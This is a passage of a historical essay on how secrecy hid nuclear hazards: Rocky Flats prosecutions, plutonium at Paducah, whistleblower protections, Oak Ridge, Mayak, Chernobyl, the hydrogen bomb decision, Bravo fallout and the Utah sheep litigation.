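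That report came from a House subcommittee under Representative Howard Wolpe, which accused Justice Department lawyers in Washington of undervaluing the case. Hassler showed that the accusation rested partly on a mistake. The lawyer who thought $1 million was enough and the one who wanted $20 million both worked in Denver, while the Washington lawyers sought $4 million to $6 million. The prosecutors also pointed out that the fine was four times the previous record for hazardous waste. These are good answers on the size of the fine, but they don't explain why nobody faced charges for false statements, which the subcommittee's general counsel, Edith Holleman, thought prosecutors could have pursued.

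The grand jurors rejected the deal and wrote their own report, which accused DOE and its contractors of an "on-going criminal enterprise". The Justice Department had already decided that the law let special grand juries report only on organized crime. Kenneth Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, had asked his superiors to let him help with a report and warned them that the jurors would write one anyway. In September 1992 Judge Sherman Finesilver sealed the jurors' report, saying that it did not meet the legal standards and that the evidence did not support it. Within days a Denver weekly, *Westword*, printed excerpts that one or more jurors had apparently leaked.

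The judge relied on grand jury secrecy, which is separate from classification and protects people who have not been charged and have had no chance to answer the accusations. When he released an edited version of the jurors' report in January 1993, he withheld the names of eight people they had wanted to indict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury’s Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. That was reasonable, and even Holleman thought the jurors' draft was not publishable. But the jurors had written it without professional help because the Justice Department refused to provide any.

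The released report described years in which DOE, its contractors and the regulators all tolerated violations of the law, but it revealed no hidden catastrophe. No legal method existed for disposing of waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, so the plant could not operate without breaking the law, and Congress knew it. The raid led DOE to suspend nuclear operations in 1989, and Buffer (2003) records in *Beyond the Buildings*, a DOE history, that weapons production never resumed. The end of the Cold War probably helped make the closure permanent.

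### Plutonium at Paducah

The gaseous diffusion plant at Paducah opened in 1952. From 1953 it also processed uranium recovered from the spent fuel of military reactors, mostly at Hanford. Chemical separation left some plutonium, neptunium and other radioactive elements in the uranium. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told a House subcommittee about the contamination. His *Health and Safety Issues Related to the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1999) cited contractor figures that Paducah had received 101,268 tons of the recovered uranium. It contained 20 to 450 times as much plutonium and similar elements as reprocessed fuel normally does.

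These elements are most dangerous inside the body, where they can lodge in bone and irradiate the surrounding tissue for years. Workers could breathe them in with uranium dust, and badges that measure radiation from outside the body would not register the exposure. Workers therefore needed respirators and regular urine tests. Cochran said that workers had carried so much uranium home on their clothes and bodies that their bed sheets turned green. Others told Congress that managers had called the contaminated powder "safe enough to eat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers Question Nuke Plant Safety*.

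Paducah's managers kept health concerns from workers. The Ironton Tribune's *Paducah, Ky., plant hid radioactive dust* describes records that the Louisville *Courier-Journal* obtained under FOIA. Some managers had resisted government advice to test workers for neptunium because they feared bad publicity and trouble with the union. In the early 1980s managers secretly listed 13 current and former workers who had developed leukaemia or related diseases. The list does not prove that the plant caused the illnesses, since that depends on how many cases a workforce of that size would normally have. But managers evidently thought a possible link was worth investigating, and their secrecy kept workers from raising the question themselves.

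These motives resemble those in the AEC's 1947 memos on the plutonium injections. There may also once have been a security concern, because a rival could have learned something about how Hanford ran its reactors from the contaminants in recycled uranium. Managers could still have handed out respirators and told workers that the dust was dangerous.

### The lawsuit and the compensation law

In June 1999 Cochran and three employees sued Lockheed Martin, which had run the plant, under the False Claims Act. This law lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and receive a share of the money recovered. They argued that Lockheed Martin had taken government money while falsely reporting that it followed safety rules. Such suits begin under seal so that the government can investigate first. DOE started assessing workers' exposure that month but could not discuss the suit, according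 to EHS Today's *Paducah Workers Seek the Truth*.

On 8 August the *Washington Post* reported that thousands of workers had been exposed to plutonium and other radioactive metals without knowing it. DOE still maintained that exposure had been minimal, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. The court lifted the seal three days later. Officials soon arrived in Paducah with apologies and promises, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Plutonium Discovery the Talk of the Town*. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered an investigation and stopped work at the plant for 24 hours to give employees radiation training. In September he said he would ask Congress to compensate thousands of sick workers. A member of Congress wanted the same for the sister plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, EHS Today reported in *Plutonium Contamination Threat Widens* (1999).

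Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act in October 2000, offering workers with certain illnesses $150,000 and medical care. In the Act, Congress found that the weapons programme had put workers at risk without their knowledge or consent because of fears of bad publicity, legal liability and demands for hazard pay. It did not mention security as a reason.

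Most workers seeking compensation for cancer had to show that their radiation dose had probably caused it. That was difficult because, according to IEER's *Paducah — Never Again*, DOE admitted in 1997 that until 1989 it had never calculated doses from material that workers inhaled or swallowed at any of its weapons plants. The Act therefore presumed that radiation had caused certain cancers in people who had worked at least 250 days at Paducah, Portsmouth or the Oak Ridge diffusion plant before February 1992, if their jobs had exposed them to radiation. Some people whose cancer had other causes probably receive compensation as a result, but missing records no longer count against these workers.

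### What happened to the people who spoke

Stone also filed a False Claims Act suit in July 1989, which the government later joined. A jury found that Rockwell had made false claims for 18 months from April 1987, and the court ordered the company to pay about $4.2 million. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that Stone could not share in the money because he was not an original source of the information behind the verdict. He had left before the plant made the pondcrete. CBS News' *High Court Tightens Whistle-Blower Rules* reported that Rockwell still had to pay the government.

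Others at Rocky Flats described retaliation. Jackie Brever, a chemical operator, testified that managers threatened her after she started talking to the FBI about the incinerator. John Krupar, a DOE inspector, testified that the plant's manager built a fence to keep him away from the pondcrete after he reported leaks. Lipsky said the FBI muzzled him and transferred him from Denver to Los Angeles after he testified to Congress in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Site Still Unsafe, Says Ex-FBI Agent*. These are their own accounts, though Brever and Krupar gave theirs to a grand jury.

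In December 1992 the Justice Department told the jurors that it was investigating them for breaking grand jury secrecy. Calhoun wrote in *Wake-up Call*, a *Westword* column, that a court order had barred them from talking about the case for two decades. Their foreman, a rancher named Wes McKinley, defied the order by writing a book with Lipsky.

In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer for the contractor URS, lost his position on a project to treat Hanford's waste, days after he gave managers a list of technical and safety concerns. The company moved him to a basement office with little to do. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that he had enough evidence of retaliation to put his case to a jury. URS settled for $4.1 million the next year without admitting retaliation.

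Tamosaitis relied on the Energy Reorganization Act, which has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems since 1978. In 1991 an appeals court held that it did not cover employees of a contractor at the Savannah River weapons plant, and Congress extended it to DOE contractors the next year. The act remains the main protection in 2026. Workers have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order an employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages. If the department takes more than a year to decide, they can go to federal court. The False Claims Act separately protects people who help expose fraud. But enforcement is weaker than the laws suggest. Congress's auditors found in 2016 that DOE had issued only two violation notices to contractors for retaliation in 20 years.

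Classification limits these protections further. A worker can take Restricted Data to DOE's inspector general, who has the clearance to read it. But the Energy Reorganization Act does not protect an employee who deliberately violates the Atomic Energy Act, for example by giving that data to a reporter. Most facts about leaks and dust are not Restricted Data, but a worker who has not seen the classification guide may not know that, and could lose their clearance and job over a mistake.

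### How long the hazards stayed hidden

The table lists the American cases covered so far and how many years passed in each before the public learned of the first event.

| Hidden hazard | Event | Disclosure | Years | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | 1945–1947 | 1976 | 31 | Newsletter report, followed in 1993 by Welsome's series naming patients |
| Mercury at Oak Ridge | From 1950 | 1983 | 33 | Newspaper's records request |
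| Uranium dust at Fernald | From 1951 | About 1984 | 33 | Well tests, then a residents' lawsuit |
| Hanford's routine iodine releases | From 1944 | 1986 | 42 | Records requests and public pressure |
| Green Run | 1949 | 1986 | 37 | The same documents, then a request by HEAL |
| Waste violations at Rocky Flats | From 1980 | 1989 | 9 | Engineer's report to the FBI |
| Other planned radiation releases | 1948–1952 | 1993 | 45 | Congress's auditors |
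| Bones taken for fallout studies | 1950s | 1995 | About 40 | Presidential inquiry |
| Plutonium at Paducah | From 1953 | 1999 | 46 | Workers' lawsuit and newspaper report |

Rocky Flats has the shortest delay partly because the count starts when the hazardous waste law took effect, although the plant had been making weapons parts since 1952. The other delays range from 31 to 46 years. All the disclosures came within 23 years, although most of the events began in the 1940s and 1950s. This suggests that the hazards came out because new laws and the end of the Cold War made it easier to ask questions. The table cannot include undisclosed hazards, so it may understate how long secrecy can last.

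### What each route needs

A records request works only if somebody wrote the information down and the person asking knows roughly what to look for. The *Appalachian Observer* could ask for the mercury reports because a state official had revealed that they existed. No request could have produced figures for dust that Fernald never measured or doses that DOE never calculated. Classification blocks records requests most directly, because agencies can lawfully refuse them.

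Insiders can report what nobody wrote down, but secrecy limits what they know. Most Paducah workers could not complain about plutonium because they did not know it was there. Insiders also need to reach someone with the power to act. Stone's 1982 memo to his employer changed nothing, but the FBI agent he spoke to could ask a judge for a warrant.

Lawsuits can force companies to produce documents and pay damages, but only if someone knows enough to sue before the legal deadline. The whistleblowers' suit could not include Union Carbide, which had run Paducah for decades, because that deadline had passed. A company can therefore escape such a suit if a hazard stays secret for long enough. These suits are also filed under seal, which can keep workers uninformed while officials investigate.

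Reporters can reach people who would never read a government report, as Welsome did with her stories on the plutonium injections. At Paducah, the *Post* made the dispute public before the court lifted the seal. But reporters depend on people willing to talk or hand over documents, and anyone with a clearance who does so takes a serious risk.

Congress can demand records that nobody else can see, and its auditors can read classified ones. Wolpe's subcommittee obtained the Justice Department's internal memos on Rocky Flats by threatening officials with contempt of Congress. But Congress needs members willing to press the agency, and in most of these cases they took an interest only after an insider, a reporter or a local group had raised the alarm. Congress also sometimes works in secret. The subcommittee questioned the Rocky Flats prosecutors in closed sessions, and the public had to wait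 for its report.

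## Hazards kept from the people who ran reactors and plants

Managers at Paducah knew the dust contained plutonium and did not tell their workers. Secrecy can also leave managers ignorant of a danger when the people who understand it work elsewhere and are not allowed to discuss it. For this reason, staff at Oak Ridge during the Second World War did not know how little enriched uranium could start a chain reaction. The Soviet Union later hid an explosion at its first plutonium plant, and its reactor designers told operators too little about a flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

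### Enriched uranium at wartime Oak Ridge

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, recalled in a talk long afterward that Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 they were learning to separate for the first bombs (Feynman, *Los Alamos From Below*). The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. He asked whether it would explode, which nobody there had considered.

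Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that the hydrogen in water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman recalled that a chain reaction could start in a solution with only about a hundredth as much uranium. The reaction would not have exploded like a bomb, but its radiation could have killed people nearby.

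One group at Los Alamos calculated how much material in solution the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and another did the same for dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the danger worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls. Staff could easily reduce the danger by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart.

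The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers redesigned the plant. When Feynman returned, he pointed at a symbol on a blueprint, guessing that it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers, who now knew what to look for, traced the pipes and found a real fault.

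Feynman told the story for laughs, and he probably exaggerated when he claimed the plant would have blown up. Quist mentions a wartime near-accident at Y-12, possibly the same episode, only as an allegation. But other evidence supports the background to Feynman's story. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, the chemist who later investigated the mercury losses, recalled that Y-12 staff could refer to uranium only by a codename, under threat of prison.

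If Feynman's account is broadly right, secrecy was the main cause of the danger. The physics was elementary to the scientists at Los Alamos, and only a security rule kept it from the people at Oak Ridge who needed it. Nobody at Los Alamos could spot the hazard because they did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. Segrè discovered the hazard by accident while trying to fix a measurement problem.

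Feynman thought explanations improved people's work as well as their safety. At Los Alamos he took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months. Some of the improvement probably came from the change of supervisor, since Feynman's predecessor had stopped managing the group.

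### The waste tank at Mayak

Mayak, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, was the first plant of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. The US military's Defense Threat Reduction Agency reports that prisoners did much of the work there, including highly technical procedures. The plant released so much radioactive waste into the Techa River that the authorities eventually had to evacuate around 20 villages.

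Mayak also stored highly radioactive liquid waste in underground steel tanks, each about 300 cubic metres according to Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*. Radioactive decay heats such waste, so the tanks had cooling systems, and one of these failed. The waste was rich in nitrates, which supply oxygen and can explode if the liquid dries out and overheats. On 29 September 1957 the uncooled tank blew up. The explosion was chemical, but it released 20 million curies of radioactivity, 2 million of which spread beyond the site, according to Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) in *Consequences of the radiation accident at the Mayak production association in 1957*.

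The Soviet Union admitted the 1957 accident only in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported that, according to the official news agency Tass, the authorities had evacuated more than 10,000 people from a contaminated strip 105 kilometres long. Economic activity did not resume there until 1978, and then only in 80 per cent of the area. Tass said there had been no casualties, and that officials had kept the accident secret because the plant was military. The American military account also reports no immediate deaths, but that excludes any later illness caused by the radiation.

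### What the CIA knew

The CIA first heard of an accident within months. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, an NZPA press agency report from November 1977, describes a CIA message of May 1958 in which Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair independently reported that an accidental atomic explosion had happened that spring. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes two later CIA reports. According to the first, from March 1959, shops in a nearby town had stopped selling local milk and meat, and a few leading citizens had angered the public by wearing radiation counters. In the second, from 1961, an informant described contaminated villages that the authorities had burned down and signs forbidding people to drink from the Techa River.

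These reports were fairly accurate about the effects but poor on the cause. They dated the accident to the winter of 1957 or the spring of 1958, and the 1961 informant did not know whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical. The Environment & Society Portal, a website on environmental history, claims that the CIA clearly understood what had happened by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry. The released papers do not support a claim that strong, though the agency withheld others.

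Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in Britain, made the accident public in *New Scientist* in November 1976. He wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated and erupted, killing hundreds of people. He had the year wrong, and Soviet officials denied the story. Critical Mass, an American citizens' group, then asked the CIA for its files under FOIA. In November 1977 the agency released 14 documents, three of which were press items, and withheld 15, citing classification, the protection of its sources and people's privacy.

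American nuclear officials did not believe the waste had exploded. Dale Myers, DOE's under secretary, told Congress in January 1978 that the department's safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" of that kind. He assumed that the Soviet Union, like the United States, kept its most dangerous waste in modern steel tanks. The Soviet waste was in steel tanks, but it exploded anyway. Understanding Society's blog post *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a Los Alamos report that instead attributed the story to a series of minor incidents embellished by rumour. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth.

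In October 1978 a panel of CIA advisers suggested publishing an unclassified account to counter "exaggerated" press stories. The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director, advised against it. Americans were intensely debating nuclear power and waste storage, and the author feared that the agency would "get caught in the middle". This reason for silence had nothing to do with protecting sources. But the account would probably have misled people, because the memo called a waste explosion "scientifically incredible", and the explosion was the main point Medvedev had got right.

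The silence did the most harm to engineers who looked after similar tanks in other countries, because they could otherwise have checked what would happen if their own cooling failed. Soviet secrecy was mainly responsible, since the CIA did not know the cause. But if the CIA had published its early reports with the sources removed, American engineers would have had a reason to ask about waste nearly twenty years before Medvedev's article.

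### How shutting down Chernobyl could raise its power

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, is the fullest account of what Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl. Known as INSAG-7, it revises the advisers' 1986 findings and includes a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to cool the fuel. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled into steam, fewer neutrons were lost, so the power tended to rise and boil more water. Designers had expected steam to lower the power overall, but as the fuel aged and operators removed extra absorbers from the core, steam came to raise it strongly.

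The control rods made this worse. Each rod had a long section that absorbed neutrons, and most had a graphite section hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel when operators raised the rod, which made the rod more effective. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started to drop, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing section reached it. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

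This mattered only if many rods were fully raised and the power was unevenly distributed. Both were true on 26 April 1986, when the operators were testing the plant's emergency power supply. The reactor had fallen well below the planned power, and they had raised almost all the rods to keep it going. The top and bottom halves of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors. As the test ran, the water flow fell and more steam formed. The shutdown rods then went in, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably a decisive factor, though they could not be certain what had started the surge.

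### Leningrad, Ignalina and the operators

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, broke and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But the ministry responsible for the reactor set up a commission, and the Shteynberg investigation concluded that its members understood that the design was to blame. In May 1976 the commission called for more work on whether the emergency shutdown system was adequate. The people running RBMK plants never learned the real cause.

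The operators did get a new rule requiring them to shut the reactor down if the control rods left in the core added up to fewer than 15. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with too few rods in place, steam had a much stronger effect on the power and an emergency shutdown might fail. The instruments that calculated the figure stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. The operators broke the rule for several hours on 25 April and again during the night of the accident. Feynman had warned the colonel at Oak Ridge about giving workers rules without explaining the reasons for them.

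Engineers measured the control rod flaw in late 1983, while starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The institute that was the design's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to limit how far operators could raise the rods, but he never imposed the limits, and nobody followed up. The IAEA's advisers blame a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

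Soviet experts then kept the flaw from foreign colleagues. By early June 1986, reports to the government's commission had identified some of the design defects. But at a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists blamed the operators and did not mention the rods. Western analysts worked out the effect for themselves, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The advisers wrote that their first report would have been different if they had known. Soviet engineers were already modifying the other reactors, so the concealment protected the designers' reputation more than it endangered the operators.

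### Secrecy or a weak safety culture?

The IAEA's advisers concluded that "safety culture", the attitudes and habits that make people put safety first, was lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. They listed the poor exchange of safety information as one of nine broad problems. They described a lack of communication between organisations, but did not say that classification rules had caused it.

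Secrecy probably contributed. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran military nuclear work such as Mayak, was also in charge of the RBMK's design, while another ministry operated plants like Chernobyl. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety also belonged to the design ministry, much as the AEC regulated itself. An organisation used to hiding accidents at weapons plants might easily hide them at power stations too, though this is an inference from how the ministry was organised.

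The Ignalina tests count against secrecy as the main explanation, because the warning reached the plants and nothing changed. The designers had all the information they needed to fix the rods but left them alone for more than two years. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also counts against that explanation, because its lessons about training and control room design were public and the IAEA concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

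If the operators on duty at Chernobyl had known the real cause of the Leningrad accident and the reason for the 15-rod rule, they might well have stopped the test. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that explaining the danger would not have been enough, because a reactor that could explode in conditions operators could not avoid should not have been running. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the Soviet commission agreed that the reactor had broken the safety standards of its time. The IAEA's advisers still thought the staff made poor decisions that night, particularly in changing the test procedure as they went along.

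Secrecy explains most of the danger at Oak Ridge and a smaller part of the Chernobyl accident, where weak regulation and complacency mattered more. At Mayak, secrecy explains the lack of warning to others much better than it explains the explosion, which began with a cooling failure.

### Sharing accident lessons since Chernobyl

The IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986) presented the advisers' first findings to a special session of the agency's member states that September. The same session adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a government to report an accident promptly if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger people in another country. This rule would clearly have covered Chernobyl, whose fallout reached much of Europe, but probably not Mayak, where the main contamination stayed inside the Soviet Union.

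The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western countries, run a reporting system for power reactors that began before Chernobyl. National authorities use it to report unusual events, their causes and the lessons for other plants. In 1989 operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Its members share reports of failures and send teams to inspect one another's plants. If such a system had worked properly in 1975, Chernobyl's staff could have learned what happened at Leningrad.

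Both systems keep most of their detailed reports confidential so that operators will admit mistakes without fearing bad publicity. This secrecy is reasonable because the people who can act on a report still receive it. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a plant has fixed a problem, and the response to the Ignalina tests failed at this step. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety partly addresses this by requiring governments to report on their plants and answer questions from other members. It covers only civilian power stations on land, so it excludes weapons plants like Mayak.

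## The hydrogen bomb decision and the fallout debate

Secrecy about accidents and waste mostly harmed people who lived or worked near a plant, while secrecy about policy affected every voter. In the winter of 1949 a small group of American officials and scientists argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and the public found out because a senator mentioned it on television. Four years later the AEC took almost a year to explain how far the fallout from such a bomb could spread. Meanwhile ranchers in Utah, who blamed fallout from smaller tests for killing their sheep, were preparing to take the government to court.

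### What the advisers wrote

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the AEC asked its scientific advisers whether it should make an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October under Oppenheimer. They spoke to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the AEC's head of intelligence, among others.

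The classified report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, though only a test explosion could confirm that it worked. If it did, designers could make it as big as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The advisers expected that a bomb an aircraft could carry would devastate hundreds of square miles, and they thought it could not be used only against military targets.

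All eight committee members opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the country to promise unconditionally never to build the weapon, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to condemn the weapon publicly and invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspections. In the same report, the committee urged the AEC to study increasing production and to develop atomic bombs for the battlefield, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general.

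The advisers also recommended declassifying enough about the super for the government to explain its policy. They proposed a public statement that named deuterium as the main fuel, described the scale of the destruction and said that the weapon had no peaceful use. They would withhold how the bomb would be ignited and the role of tritium. The advisers, who knew the secrets as well as anyone, thought the public could discuss the policy without those details.

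### Truman's decision

On 1 November, two days after the meeting, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, revealed on air that the country was working on a super bomb. Roebke (2021) points out in *To the Grave*, a review of Wellerstein's book, that the television programme was about secrecy.

The five AEC commissioners voted three to two against going ahead. Truman then asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, had read the scientists' report, strongly disagreed with it and lobbied the president to build the bomb. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal had misgivings. Truman agreed within minutes and announced the decision the same day in a short statement.

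The AEC censored Bethe's article against the bomb, which came out that April, after the president had decided. The published transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing revealed that the AEC's advisers had opposed the all-out effort. The public could not read their report until the mid-1970s.

### Bravo

In the same report, the advisers had warned of "very grave contamination problems" and possible global effects from the radioactivity of a few super bombs. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released energy equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on inhabited islands to the east. The Navy and Air Force evacuated 28 American servicemen and more than 230 islanders over the next three days.

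On 11 March the AEC announced that these people had been exposed to some radiation, that nobody had burns and that all were well. Within days many people from Rongelap, the worst affected inhabited atoll, developed skin burns and began to lose their hair. The AEC did not mention in its announcement a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members reached port with radiation sickness on 14 March. One of them died that September.

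The AEC published its first full account of the fallout on 15 February 1955, eleven and a half months after the test. It estimated that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival there might have depended on leaving quickly or taking shelter. Cities therefore needed to prepare for fallout that could kill people far beyond the reach of the blast, but local officials had spent most of a year planning for nuclear war without this information.

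There was a security argument for the delay, since fallout can reveal how a bomb was made, as Roebke notes. But Japanese scientists already had ash from the *Lucky Dragon* to analyse, and a rival could have learned much less about the design from the size of the contaminated area than from the ash. By November 1954 the physicist Ralph Lapp was publishing his own estimates of the danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the AEC, by staying silent, was keeping the figures mainly from Americans.

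### The sheep near the Nevada test site

In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded eleven bombs in Nevada. Two of them, Nancy in March and Harry in May, produced most of the fallout that reached 11,710 sheep grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the site. That spring and summer 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. After investigating, the AEC concluded in January 1954 that radiation had played no part, and the owners sued the following year.

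Judge Sherman Christensen heard the case in Salt Lake City in 1956. He found the government negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to find out where the sheep were. The case then depended on whether fallout had killed the animals. Almost all the experts said it had not and blamed drought, malnutrition and disease. Christensen ruled for the government.

In 1979 Congress held hearings on the health effects of the tests and released several classified documents. The owners used the documents to ask the court to set aside its judgment, and the case went back to Christensen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported his decision of 4 August 1982. A House subcommittee had already concluded that the government had lied about the dangers of fallout.

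Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, found that government representatives had deceived him. The most important evidence came from Hanford, where scientists had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant sheep. One group of ewes bore nine lambs, of which four were stillborn and the rest averaged about half the weight of lambs in other groups. A government veterinarian had reported that most of the Utah lambs were born dead, at about half the normal size. The AEC told the court that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen at Hanford, and it mentioned the lamb study only in footnotes.

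Christensen also found that Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped the government's lawyers, had pressured witnesses. Three of the first veterinarians on the scene had thought radiation contributed to the deaths. Trum sent one of them, Robert Thompsett, a model letter withdrawing his opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. Trum spent three hours with another, Robert Veenstra, who told him his view had not materially changed. When the owners asked in writing whether anyone involved had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees". The judge called this answer intentionally evasive and untrue.

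Christensen found no central conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. Officials wanted to protect weapons testing, which they thought the country needed, and some of them also wanted to discourage lawsuits. ACHRE later found the same mixture of security and public relations in the human radiation experiments. Christensen ordered a new trial and deliberately left open whether fallout had killed the sheep.

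### The reversal

The new trial never took place, because in 1985 a federal appeals court reversed the decision by five votes to two. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the owners could have gotten all the important information in 1956. They had the AEC's file, including the veterinarians' original opinions, and the government had offered to let them question its investigators. The Hanford comparison cited the earlier experiments, so their lawyers could have looked them up. The witnesses accused of hiding evidence had all denied it under oath.

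Seth also thought the lamb study proved less than Christensen believed. The Hanford ewes had developed damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes had not, which experts considered the decisive difference. The owners had waited 25 years, and the court thought changing attitudes to nuclear testing were no reason to reopen an old judgment.

Judge Monroe McKay dissented, arguing that the question was whether the government had tried to make the lamb study hard to find, whether or not a more diligent lawyer could have found it. He thought a footnote could be a useful compromise between disclosing a document and suppressing it. He also objected that the majority had never seen the witnesses, while Christensen had presided over both trials.

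The majority's argument about the veterinarians was strong, because the owners knew before the first trial that some of the veterinarians had changed their minds. Its argument about the lamb study was less convincing. Seth wrote that all the Hanford data had been public in 1953, but Christensen had found that a complete report on the lambs came out only in 1957. The reversal settled the legal case, but it did not show that the government had been candid or that fallout was harmless to the sheep. Later estimates of the radiation dose conflicted because researchers made different assumptions about how much fallout had reached the animals.

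Formal classification was only part of the ranchers' problem. The government had also run the tests, measured the fallout, investigated the deaths and employed most of the experts. Christensen called this a "virtual monopoly of knowledge". Declassifying a few documents would have helped the ranchers, but they would still have needed independent scientists to interpret them.

### Rule by guardians

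The political scientist Robert Dahl worried about this kind of dependence for decades. In a 1953 essay quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it a plain fact that democracy was not working effectively for atomic energy policy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he examined the argument that such decisions belong to "guardians". An essay drawn from the book describes them as a highly trained elite with the moral and practical knowledge to achieve the public good and the will to pursue it. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, the objection is that guardianship conflicts with the principle that citizens are equals.

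Oppenheimer's committee understood the weapon and thought hard about the ethics of using it, but its members were not ideal guardians. Physicists have no special authority on whether a country should threaten to kill millions of civilians, and the members disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union refused to renounce the weapon too. They could also misjudge the facts. They thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but it tested one of the same basic kind as the American weapon in six.

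The experts also lost, because an elected president overruled them on the advice of three officials. The decision was therefore hardly rule by scientists, but it resembled guardianship in that very few people could take part in the argument.

The sheep case fits Dahl's concern better. Trum thought that only evidence he considered objective should decide the matter, and he later said that the lamb study would have confused the court. He was deciding what a judge could be trusted to understand in a case his own side could lose. Whatever his intentions, people in that position are poor guardians because they have too strong an interest in the outcome.

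### Secrecy that the public approves

*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, as observing that democratic values can supply strong arguments for secrecy as well as against it. Voters may want a defence policy that would fail if everyone knew the details. To reconcile secrecy with democracy, he and Amy Gutmann proposed that officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and must admit that they are hiding something. Citizens could then decide in advance whether the secrecy was justified and review the details afterwards.

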